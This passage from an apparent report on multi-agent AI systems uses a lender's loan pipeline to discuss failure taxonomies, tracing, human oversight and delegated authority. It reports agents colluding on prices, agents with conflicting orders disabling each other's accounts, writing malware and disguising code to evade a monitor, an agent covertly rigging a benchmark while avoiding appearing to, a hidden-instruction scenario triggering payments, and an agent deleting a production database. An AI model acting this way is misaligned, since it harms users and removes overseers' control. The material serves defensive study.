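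2. Run the existing four agents on the same files with the same model, documents and tools.
3. Run the single agent again with as many tokens as the team used. It could handle each file three times and take a majority vote.
4. For each design, record wrong approvals, wrong refusals, referrals, tokens and time.
5. Read the files on which the designs disagreed, to find out what made the difference.

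The third step separates the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. If the team beats the ordinary single agent but not the one with the larger computing budget, the lender can get the same benefit from a single agent, without any handoffs.

Small differences can easily be luck. Suppose the team and the single agent both process 200 files, and on 20 of them only one is right, the team on 14 and the single agent on 6. The team's accuracy is four percentage points higher, but two equally good designs would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. If the same pattern continued over 400 files, with the team right on 28 of 40, that probability would fall to about 2%.

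Token costs are unlikely to determine whether a lender should use several agents. If a bad loan loses $44,000, as in the earlier example, a team that prevented one more bad loan in every 1,000 files would save $44 per file, probably far more than its extra tokens cost. But if the team also turned away eight more sound borrowers in the same 1,000 files, at a loss of $6,000 each, it would lose $48,000, more than the $44,000 it saved. The lender therefore has to count bad loans approved and sound borrowers rejected separately.

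The ordinary loan file looks more like the crafting task than the financial research, because most steps can't start until the previous one is finished. One agent could well do the work of the analyst, the recommender and the coordinator, with the extractor kept separate for security. But if an applicant has 15 loan contracts, several extractors could read them at the same time.

The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes models. In the designs Anthropic reviewed, much of the structure handled tasks that the model could now do without it.

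## Failures that arise between agents

Testing several designs can show the lender which one decides best, but finding out why the others went wrong requires reading the traces, the time-ordered records of the messages, tool calls and outputs in each run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces on a large scale and sorted the failures they found into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

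### The MAST taxonomy

Six experts read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and named the problems they saw. They then refined the definitions until people labelling the same traces independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model applied the finished list to a larger collection, which the revised version of the study extends to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building agent systems.

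| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
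| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

In one design failure, the chief product officer in ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, sometimes took over the chief executive's role and made the final decisions. In a case of misalignment, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't say so, and the login failed. In a verification failure, a chess program passed a check because its code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

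The name of the middle group is a little misleading, because its most common failure, an agent acting against its own reasoning, doesn't require a second agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of all failures.

Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes on ChatDev. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6.

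The traces come from older models, such as GPT-4o, but some of the pattern also appears in newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and repeating steps was the most common failure with all three. Incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a run often fails because an agent accepted a wrong result.

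*MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in characteristic ways, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure. The shares of failures reported in MAST are approximate because they come mostly from one model's labels. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that a designer cannot tell from a system's blueprint which of MAST's 14 failure modes the system is likely to show. Pitre and colleagues instead emphasize errors that a team fails to correct, but they studied only debates between agents.

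### Identical agents and shared resources

Multi-agent systems can fail even when no agent is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from the interaction of controllers that all work as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. A loop without a stopping rule is a similar failure, since every message in it is reasonable. By contrast, when an error passes along a pipeline or agents in a debate agree too soon, at least one agent has something wrong.

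Anthropic produced several such failures in its August 2026 experiments. One cause was that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at once. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the name "mvp-game-loop". For two agents picked at random, the chance that both had chosen that name was

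(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35%

Agents can make similar choices even when they can talk to each other. When Anthropic asked a group of such agents to each build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

Identical choices do more damage when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests help an agent only while the others send fewer, so once all the agents send them, they only add traffic for the system to handle.

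The same could happen to a lender. Suppose 50 extractors query a credit bureau that can answer ten requests a minute. If each extractor retries every second, the bureau receives 3,000 requests a minute. A quota of one request per extractor every five minutes would reduce that to ten a minute. The software that carries the requests should enforce the quota, because an instruction in a prompt works only if every agent obeys it.

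Anthropic did not test quotas. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates. A quota depends on none of these, and the lender would only need to test whether urgent files still get through.

The remedy for clashing names is to have code give each agent ownership of its own files and a unique label for its work. The evidence for this is indirect. In Anthropic's game experiment, some teams avoided conflicts by keeping to separate files, but those agents did so unprompted, and Anthropic did not compare this with an imposed rule.

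Ownership does not help when the agents' decisions are reasonable individually but harmful in combination. In a second illustration, 40 recommenders each handle one loan application from a dental practice, and each proposes approval because dentists rarely default. Each loan looks sound, but a change in insurance rules that hurts every dentist would put all 40 at risk at once. Code that tracks the whole loan book can cap the amount lent to any one trade, which no recommender could do from a single file.

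Using a mix of models might also spread the risk, though none of these experiments tested this on a queue or a loan book. The evidence from debates is mixed. Pitre and colleagues found that failed teams made up of one model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams did, but had fewer communication failures.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product repeatedly set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. The agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

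Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price. The important measure is how far the price is above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report for this version.

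In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many rounds. Two agents told to pursue long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, while two told to pursue only immediate profit stayed close to it.

The paper's mathematical model explains why sellers need no agreement. Suppose both charge a high price until one undercuts the other, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let π_c be a seller's profit per round at the shared high price, π_d its profit in the round when it undercuts, and π* its profit per round under competition. The discount factor δ says how much the seller values next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the high price pays when

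π_c / (1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δπ* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π*)

If the three profits are $10, $16 and $6, the right-hand side is 0.6. A seller that values next round's profit at 60% or more of this round's does better by not undercutting, even if the sellers have never communicated. The threat works only if a seller can see that its rival has cut prices.

Keppo and colleagues used this calculation to predict which differences between sellers would weaken collusion, then tested those differences and several others. They do not claim that language models carry out the calculation.

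| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Using different models is therefore a tested remedy, but only some differences help. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed the price, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a simple Q-learning algorithm, which finds profitable prices by trial and error, worked much better. The algorithm could not interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites research from 2020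 showing that two Q-learning sellers can still learn to collude with each other.

Adding sellers is a less dependable way to prevent collusion than the table suggests, since Anthropic reports collusion in games with three to eight agents. Those agents could use a private channel or a public board, which may have made coordination easier. Keppo and colleagues also told agents running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, and the instruction changed the agents' behaviour.

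All of this evidence comes from simulations, as does an earlier case reported by the journalist Tangermann, in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel while running a vending machine. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data because companies have only recently started using language models for pricing.

Agents that sell services to a decision system could learn to keep their prices high. Suppose extractors from three suppliers bid for each of the lender's files and can see all past bids. Each bids in its own supplier's interest, but each may learn that a low bid leads its rivals to bid lower later, and so keep its bids high. The lender then pays too much, even though no agent has broken a rule. It could keep the bids secret, which would make undercutting harder for rivals to detect, or include a bidder that uses a different algorithm. The pricing results support both measures,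 but they do not come from this kind of auction.

Companies with different roles in a market may also harm consumers without any agreement between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work on platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which leaves consumers worse off.

### Agents with contradictory orders

In an experiment based on behaviour seen in real use, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals. The agents, all copies of the same model, had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, one in Go, one in Rust and one in TypeScript. None of them knew about the others at first, and each run lasted four hours.

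With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that found and stopped competing programs. Some wrote self-replicating malware or disguised their code as another agent's. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would not stop it. No user had asked for sabotage, but the conflict began with the orders, each of which was reasonable on its own.

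Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and recorded how the conflict ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each* quotes Business Insider's figure for the share of episodes that the two oldest models settled by force.

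| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | About 60% ended by force; dozens of runs never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours; in some Mythos Preview runs, a lockout came before a truce |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, some after a lockout that the agents reversed |

Newer models did better overall, but they did not become more restrained as they became more capable. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce with them, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. An agent that locks another out for an hour may do real damage in that time, even if the episode later counts as a truce.

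### Why a truce can fail the users

Agents can reach a truce with each other and still fail the people who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions.

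At most one of the three users could have got what they wanted. The problem is that the agents decided which one by holding a tournament. The user who asked for Go might employ only Go programmers and not care about speed. That user never agreed to the tournament, and the agent had no authority to enter it on the user's behalf. In many other truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in, which left the decision to the people entitled to make it.

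At a lender, the same bargain could be hard to notice. Suppose the sales department's agent is told to approve 70% of applications, the risk department's agent is told to keep defaults below 3%, and both can edit the required coverage ratio. They might keep changing it back and forth, or they might compromise on 1.20. The compromise looks like good teamwork, but it would let through the applicant whose ratio is exactly 1.20. The lender's policy requires 1.25, and nobody with the power to change the policy has done so.

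The same problem can arise within a single model. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied prompts that give a model two opposing roles with equal authority. The model may recognise that the roles conflict and favour one in its answer without telling the user. Merging the lender's sales and risk agents into one would therefore not solve the problem and might hide it.

### Deciding conflicts in advance

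The simplest protection for the lender is to let only the credit committee change the threshold, so that the agents cannot fight over it or trade it away. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* similarly recommends that organisations isolate agents from core systems, grant them only the access they need and monitor their logs. Neither ThaiCERT nor Anthropic tested these measures in the three-agent conflict. However, an agent without administrator rights could not have disabled the others' accounts, though it might have overwritten their work.

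It would also help if each agent posted its orders, its owner and the resources it intends to change before starting. Code could then flag two agents that plan to change the same thing. Anthropic's agents started without knowing about each other, and the more successful episodes depended on agents recognising that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. That makes early disclosure promising, but Anthropic did not test it.

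*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends settling the conflicts that remain with explicit rules for which role takes priority in each type of task, or with a separate agent that only arbitrates. It does not test this advice, and the most closely related experiments had mixed results. Giving the chief executive agent in ChatDev the final say improved the system's results, but naming a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game experiment, and Pitre and colleagues found that a supervisor did not reduce overall failures in debates. The agents in these experiments did not have contradictory orders from different users.

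Stating in a prompt whose instructions take priority may not be enough, because the order of the text can also determine which instruction a model follows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models with conflicting instructions and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first one 23% to 63% of the time. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first in the system message, where developers normally put standing rules, lost most conflicts with later lines.

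The lender should name a person, such as its head of credit, to resolve conflicts between departments, and have code enforce that choice. When sales and risk give incompatible orders, the software can freeze the disputed setting at its last approved value and send both orders to that person. The agents can propose a compromise, but it takes effect only with that person's approval.

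## How a failure is traced to its source

A label such as "incorrect verification" names a kind of failure. A lender that has approved the wrong loan also needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. It can find out only if the software recorded enough at the time.

### What a trace must record

Some logs contain only what each agent wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed runs logged this way and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failed runs with complete traces and had a model look for the faulty step in each. It found 17% of the faulty steps from the agents' outputs alone, and 30% when it could also see each agent's input and the system's prompts, tools and design.

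For a loan decision, the trace should answer questions like these:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input documents and their versions | Did the extractor read the final accounts or a draft? |
| Each agent's full context | Did the request specify the year? |
| Messages, in order | Did the recommender act before or after a correction? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the tool return a wrong figure, or did the agent pick the wrong one? |
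| Versions of the model and its instructions | Did the errors begin after an update? |
| Permissions | Could the verifier open the accounts? |
| Human actions | What did the credit officer see, open and change? |

### The trace of the misread figure

Suppose the lender approved its applicant on the misread cash flow of $190,000, although a verifier was supposed to reread page 7. A shortened trace might look like this:

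| Step | Who acted | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Loan file, policy | Request for the 2025 cash flow |
| 2 | Extractor | The request, final accounts | Call to the table parser for page 7 |
| 3 | Table parser | Page 7 | 2025: 180; 2024: 190 (thousands) |
| 4 | Extractor | The parser's result | Cash flow for 2025: $190,000 |
| 5 | Analyst | $190,000; debt payments of $150,000 | Ratio of 1.27 |
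| 6 | Recommender | Ratio; required ratio of 1.25 | Proposal to approve |
| 7 | Verifier | Proposal, handoff record, permission to open the accounts | "Accepted", with no call to open page 7 |
| 8 | Credit officer | Proposal, verifier's result | Loan approved |

An investigator can work backwards from the approval at step 8, which matches the proposal. The proposal follows from the ratio, and the ratio is correct for a cash flow of $190,000. But the extractor's figure at step 4 differs from the parser's result at step 3. The parser was right, and the coordinator had asked for the right year, so the error first appears at step 4. Without a record of step 3, the lender could not tell whether the parser or the extractor had caused the error, and might replace the wrong one.

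The extractor introduced the error, but the verifier had the last assigned chance to correct it, at step 7. The harm came at step 8, when the credit officer committed the lender's money. The officer could also have opened page 7, so someone else might place the last chance at step 8. Each step involves a different party because the lender assigned reading, checking and approving separately. The possible repairs also differ by step, such as having code compare column headings, or rejecting any verdict from a verifier that has not opened the page.

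Researchers also differ on which step to blame. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that many later studies use, the correct answer is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the loan case, that is the extractor's step 4. Chen and colleagues instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch the error, they choose the step where that agent missed it, which here is the verifier's step 7. The same diagnosis could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

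### How well a model finds the faulty step

The simplest automatic method is to give a model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. *AgenTracer* reported accuracy generally below 10% for the leading reasoning models of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When, where short logs average nine steps and long ones 29.

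| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act at many steps. The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8's lead on the long logs is a difference of one log.

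Specialised methods do somewhat better than earlier ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, map which steps used which results and trace the failure back from the final answer. They separate the source of an error from the steps that only passed it on, then ask a model which repair would have prevented the failure. Their method identified the right step more often than the previous best, by 4.4 percentage points on short logs and 3.5 on long ones. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network on a language model's internal activity as it processed each log. They improved on the strongest method they compared by 5.7 and 9.2 points.

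Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable, because experts also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

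Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three annotators on shared guidelines and asked each to identify the earliest step where someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of 536 failures, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. A lender should therefore define "the faulty step" before asking a person or a model to find it.

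The fault may also lie outside the agents, such as in a broken tool or a badly written test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling this out first, and recording "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. It also keeps a model's proposed diagnosis separate from the one a person signs. Letting the model run code can help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could rerun tests judged whether the agent or the task was at fault, and it agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929). Weaker models blamed the task too often.

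### Changing one step, or planting a fault

Reading a log can suggest a cause but cannot confirm it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that establishing what caused a failure requires an experiment. The investigator restores the run at the suspect point, changes one thing and lets the agents continue.

For the loan, the software would restart the system and reuse the recorded results for steps 1 to 3. It would then replace $190,000 with $180,000 at step 4 and let the later agents run. If the recommender now proposes referral, the misread figure probably changed the recommendation. An agent's answer can also change by chance, so the lender should repeat the test several times and compare it with replays that keep the $190,000 figure. A separate replay could make the verifier open page 7.

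Replay has so far improved accuracy only modestly, raising the share of faulty steps found from 30.3% to 33.3% in Chen and colleagues' test. It can also test only the steps that someone already suspects.

Fault injection, used in the snowball experiment and REPA, plants a known error in a run that would otherwise succeed. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts a fault, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. AgenTracer used replay and planted faults to create training data for a small diagnostic model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%.

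The lender could swap the two years' figures in an old file and check whether its diagnostic tool traces the resulting error to the right step. Planted faults may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own, so the test should also include some real failures.

### Using the topology

The way agents are linked suggests which faults to look for. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pipelines were prone to losing information between stages, centralised systems to verification failures, and agents with a shared message store to drifting from the original task.

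The researchers told a model a system's topology, the usual failure rates for that topology and the typical warning signs before it assigned MAST failure modes to 851 traces. With this information, a smaller model's average F1 across the 14 modes rose from 0.173 to 0.350, and a stronger model's from 0.372 to 0.399. The researchers estimate that processing 1,000 traces from one system would cost about 6% as much with the smaller model as with the stronger one.

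This method identifies the type of failure but not the step where it occurred. The large gain may also depend on the data. Each software framework in the main test had only one pattern of links between agents, so the failure rates could reflect the framework as much as the pattern. On a second collection with more varied systems and planted faults, the smaller model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321.

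### Repairing a failure or just running it again

Many teams respond to a failed run by restarting it. In an August 2026 study, Luan and colleagues tested whether this fixes anything. They ran 200 web tasks on three agent frameworks, all using a DeepSeek model, and kept the 536 runs that failed.

A complete rerun produced the same failure 68.0% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the fault raised this to 80.8%, and the advantage was larger when there were more steps to replay. The researchers then compared ways of fixing the failures:

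| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart after the system reviews its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart with criticism from another agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay and intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay and intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay and intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

For the last method, rules and a model checked for signs such as repeated actions or an ignored requirement, then gave an instruction suited to the problem. The result for a random step roughly indicates how many runs might recover by chance, so most of the 20.1% probably reflects real repairs, though four-fifths of the failures remained. The study does not show how much came from choosing the right step and how much from the better instruction.

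A successful rerun can also hide the original fault. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the system could not obtain the weather records. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30% but said it had relied on general historical patterns. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

Suppose the lender's extractor misreads this page one time in five. A single rerun would be correct 80% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. The chance that every rerun would be correct without a change falls below 5% only after 14 reruns.

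Comparing several runs is more informative than checking only whether the last one worked. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) presents a visual tool for comparing runs. Two runs may obtain the same information through different agents and tools, so the visual tool aligns them by the information obtained instead of by step number. A developer can see where the runs diverge and then open the original log at that point.

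For the loan, the milestones might be the cash flow, the debt payments and the ratio. If eight runs have a cash flow of $180,000 and two have $190,000, the developer knows to check the steps that produced the cash flow. Yan and colleagues designed the tool with five developers and evaluated it through a case study and expert interviews. Neither method measures how much faster or more accurate the tool makes a diagnosis.

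### Runs that cannot be repeated exactly

A restored run may differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The lender should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with another replay.

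The differences never changed the final outcome, but the test used a fixed program instead of a language model. A model hosted by a supplier may answer the same request differently, and outside services also change. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run.

Replay can also repeat real actions. Once the agents pass the changed step, their tools are live again, so the lender should run replays in a test copy that cannot send letters or approve loans.

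### Explanations, privacy and volume

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused its output. Zheng and colleagues found that small models' internal activity could be a better guide to a faulty step than their answers. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a simple classifier that read its internal activity found it 48% of the time. The classifier had been trained on labelled failures, which may explain part of the gap. The study also tested how models diagnose failures, not how they make loan decisions. Still, if the extractor writes that it used the 2025 column, the lender should check this against the parser's recorded result.

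A full trace contains the applicant's bank statements, tax details and anything else the agents read. Leaving these inputs out protects privacy but makes faults harder to find. In Chen and colleagues' test, omitting inputs lowered the share of faulty steps found from 30% to 19%. The lender could keep the documents in a restricted store and put only a reference and version number in the trace. An investigator with permission could then retrieve the documents unless the lender had deleted them. The law may require the lender to keep certain logs.

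People cannot read every trace. Experts in a study by In and colleagues took about 31 minutes per long log, so 200 such logs would take one expert over 100 hours. Keeping only the failed runs would not help, because a wrongly approved loan looks like a success until the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. The lender should keep the traces of all its decisions for at least that long and have people read the traces for loans that default, for files on which the agents disagreed, and for a random sample of the rest.

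## Where people can intervene in the system

A trace helps the lender only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a bad loan, a person needs an earlier chance to change what the agents do. People can intervene at six points, from choosing the goals to reversing a result.

| Point | What the person sees in the loan case | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and permitted options | The policy, the possible outcomes and each agent's tools | The last approved settings stay in force |
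| Accepting the data | The handoff record, with any unresolved conflicts | The file waits, and no agent may use the figure |
| Approving the decision | The proposal, the evidence and the verifier's result | The application stays open and passes to another officer |
| Releasing the action | The exact payee, account and amount | No money leaves |
| Stopping the system | The agents now running and the actions about to go out | The agents carry on until they finish or reach a limit |
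| Reversing the result | What the system did, what can still be undone and until when | The result becomes permanent |

Until a loan is paid out, the lender can guard against an officer's failure to respond by having the software wait. The software should not approve or refuse an application just because nobody has read the proposal, since the lender would then either grant loans whenever its officers were busy or turn away sound businesses. Once agents are running or a payment has gone out, the process continues unless someone steps in, so the lender needs automatic limits and a warning before the deadline for reversing a payment.

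Deciding which options a system may choose is the intervention with the widest reach, because it applies to every case. Utah, which lets some companies test AI prescribing under state supervision, relies heavily on such limits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an acne system from the company Nolla Health may prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments, and must block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. If code enforces the list of permitted treatments, the system can't prescribe a pill, so no doctor has to catch that error.

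The data acceptance step is a good time to settle the conflict between the accounts ($180,000) and the bank statements ($189,000). If the officer learns of the conflict only when approving the decision, the agents will already have used one of the figures to calculate a ratio and prepare a proposal.

Approval and release are separate steps because details can change between them. An officer may approve a loan on Monday, and the applicant's bank details may change on Tuesday. Before releasing the payment, code should compare it with what the officer approved and require the officer's approval again if they differ.

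### Approval, veto, later review and sampling

A person can oversee an action in four ways. With approval before action, the system does not act until a person agrees. With a veto, the system announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. With review afterwards, the system acts at once and a person checks every case later. With sampling, a person checks only a share of the cases.

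The choice between approval and later review depends on how much harm would remain after a late discovery. Suppose an action is wrong with probability q and a wrong action does harm H. If a reviewer who finds the mistake afterwards can undo a share r of the harm, later review leaves an average harm of q(1 − r)H per case. Approval prevents that harm but costs d, the price of waiting for an answer. The reviewer's time costs about the same either way, so approval is better when

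q(1 − r)H > d

This assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong action, which real reviewers do not. The following figures are invented, with 5% of actions wrong:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Share that can be undone | Average lasting harm | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out a loan | $44,000 | 20% | $1,760 | $50 | Approval |
| Send a refusal | $6,000 | 70% | $90 | $50 | Approval |
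| Ask for a missing bank statement | $20 | 0% | $1 | $50 | Later review |
| Hold a payment that looks fraudulent | $200 | 90% | $1 | $2,000 | Later review |

A mistaken request for a bank statement can't be undone, but it does too little harm to justify waiting for approval. Holding a suspicious payment is urgent and easy to reverse, so the software should act first and tell an officer immediately afterwards.

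The choice between prior approval and later review is closer for refusals. If the lender let applicants reopen a refusal within a month, it might undo 90% of the harm. The average lasting harm would then fall to $30, and later review would be cheaper than prior approval. But these calculations, like the earlier ones, leave out the applicant's own losses, which is a good reason to keep requiring human approval before a refusal.

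A veto works only if someone reviews the action before the deadline. If officers check 90% of payouts in time, the other 10% go ahead unchecked. The average lasting harm is then 10% of $1,760, or $176 per loan, and the lender still has to delay every payment. A veto suits actions that can wait briefly but not indefinitely, such as closing an application that has been incomplete for 60 days. An officer could have two days to object, and the applicant could still reapply after the closure.

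Sampling saves reviewers' time but leaves most individual mistakes in place. Its main use is to find faults that recur, such as an agent that keeps asking one bank's customers for the wrong form. If k cases contain the same fault and a person checks 10% of all cases at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty case is about

1 − 0.9ᵏ

This is 41% for five faulty cases and 90% for 22. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against rare mistakes that do great harm.

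### Authority in a chain of agents

An officer's approval is useful only if the agents can't act beyond it, and this becomes harder to ensure when agents give work to other agents. The basic rule is that an agent may pass on only authority that it holds, and only as much as the task needs:

helper's authority ⊆ coordinator's authority ∩ what the task needs

Here ∩ means what the two sets have in common, and ⊆ means that the helper gets no more than that. If the coordinator can read this applicant's whole file and starts a helper to summarise 15 loan contracts, the helper should be able to read only those contracts. If a helper could have more authority than the coordinator, the coordinator could gain any power it lacked by starting a helper that had it.

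An agent can also get around the limits on its own permissions by sending a request to an agent that has more. Suppose the lender adds a payment agent that can send money. If it acts on any message from another agent, the extractor can trigger a payment by requesting one, and a hidden instruction in a document that the extractor reads can cause it to do so. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the payment software has to check who made the original request and whether that person or agent had the authority to make it. As discussed earlier, current agent protocols don't express such delegated authority well.

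The software enforces these limits through credentials, the digital keys that an agent presents when it uses a tool. A narrow credential might allow only one operation on one applicant's file, which limits the damage if an agent misuses it. If the credential expires after 15 minutes, a forgotten or stolen copy stops working then.

Even with narrow credentials, one approval can cover actions that the person never saw. Suppose an officer approves the coordinator's request to "resolve the missing documents". The coordinator divides the task among several helpers. One writes to the applicant, another orders a credit report, and a third asks the applicant's largest customer to confirm a contract. The customer now knows that the business is seeking a loan, although the one-line request the officer approved didn't mention the customer.

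An agent might also exceed an approval after the officer gives it, by changing the amount or by paying twice because the first attempt seemed to fail. The lender should therefore limit each approval to one use, give it an expiry time, and tie it to the exact action, payee, amount and file version, so that it lapses if any of these details changes.

If the agents asked for approval of every small step, the officer would have too many requests to review, so some approvals have to cover a group of actions. For example, the officer could allow the agents to send up to three document requests within the next week, and only to the applicant.

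### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, a single coding agent with too broad a credential deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups on the same storage volume with one request. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, it took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption.

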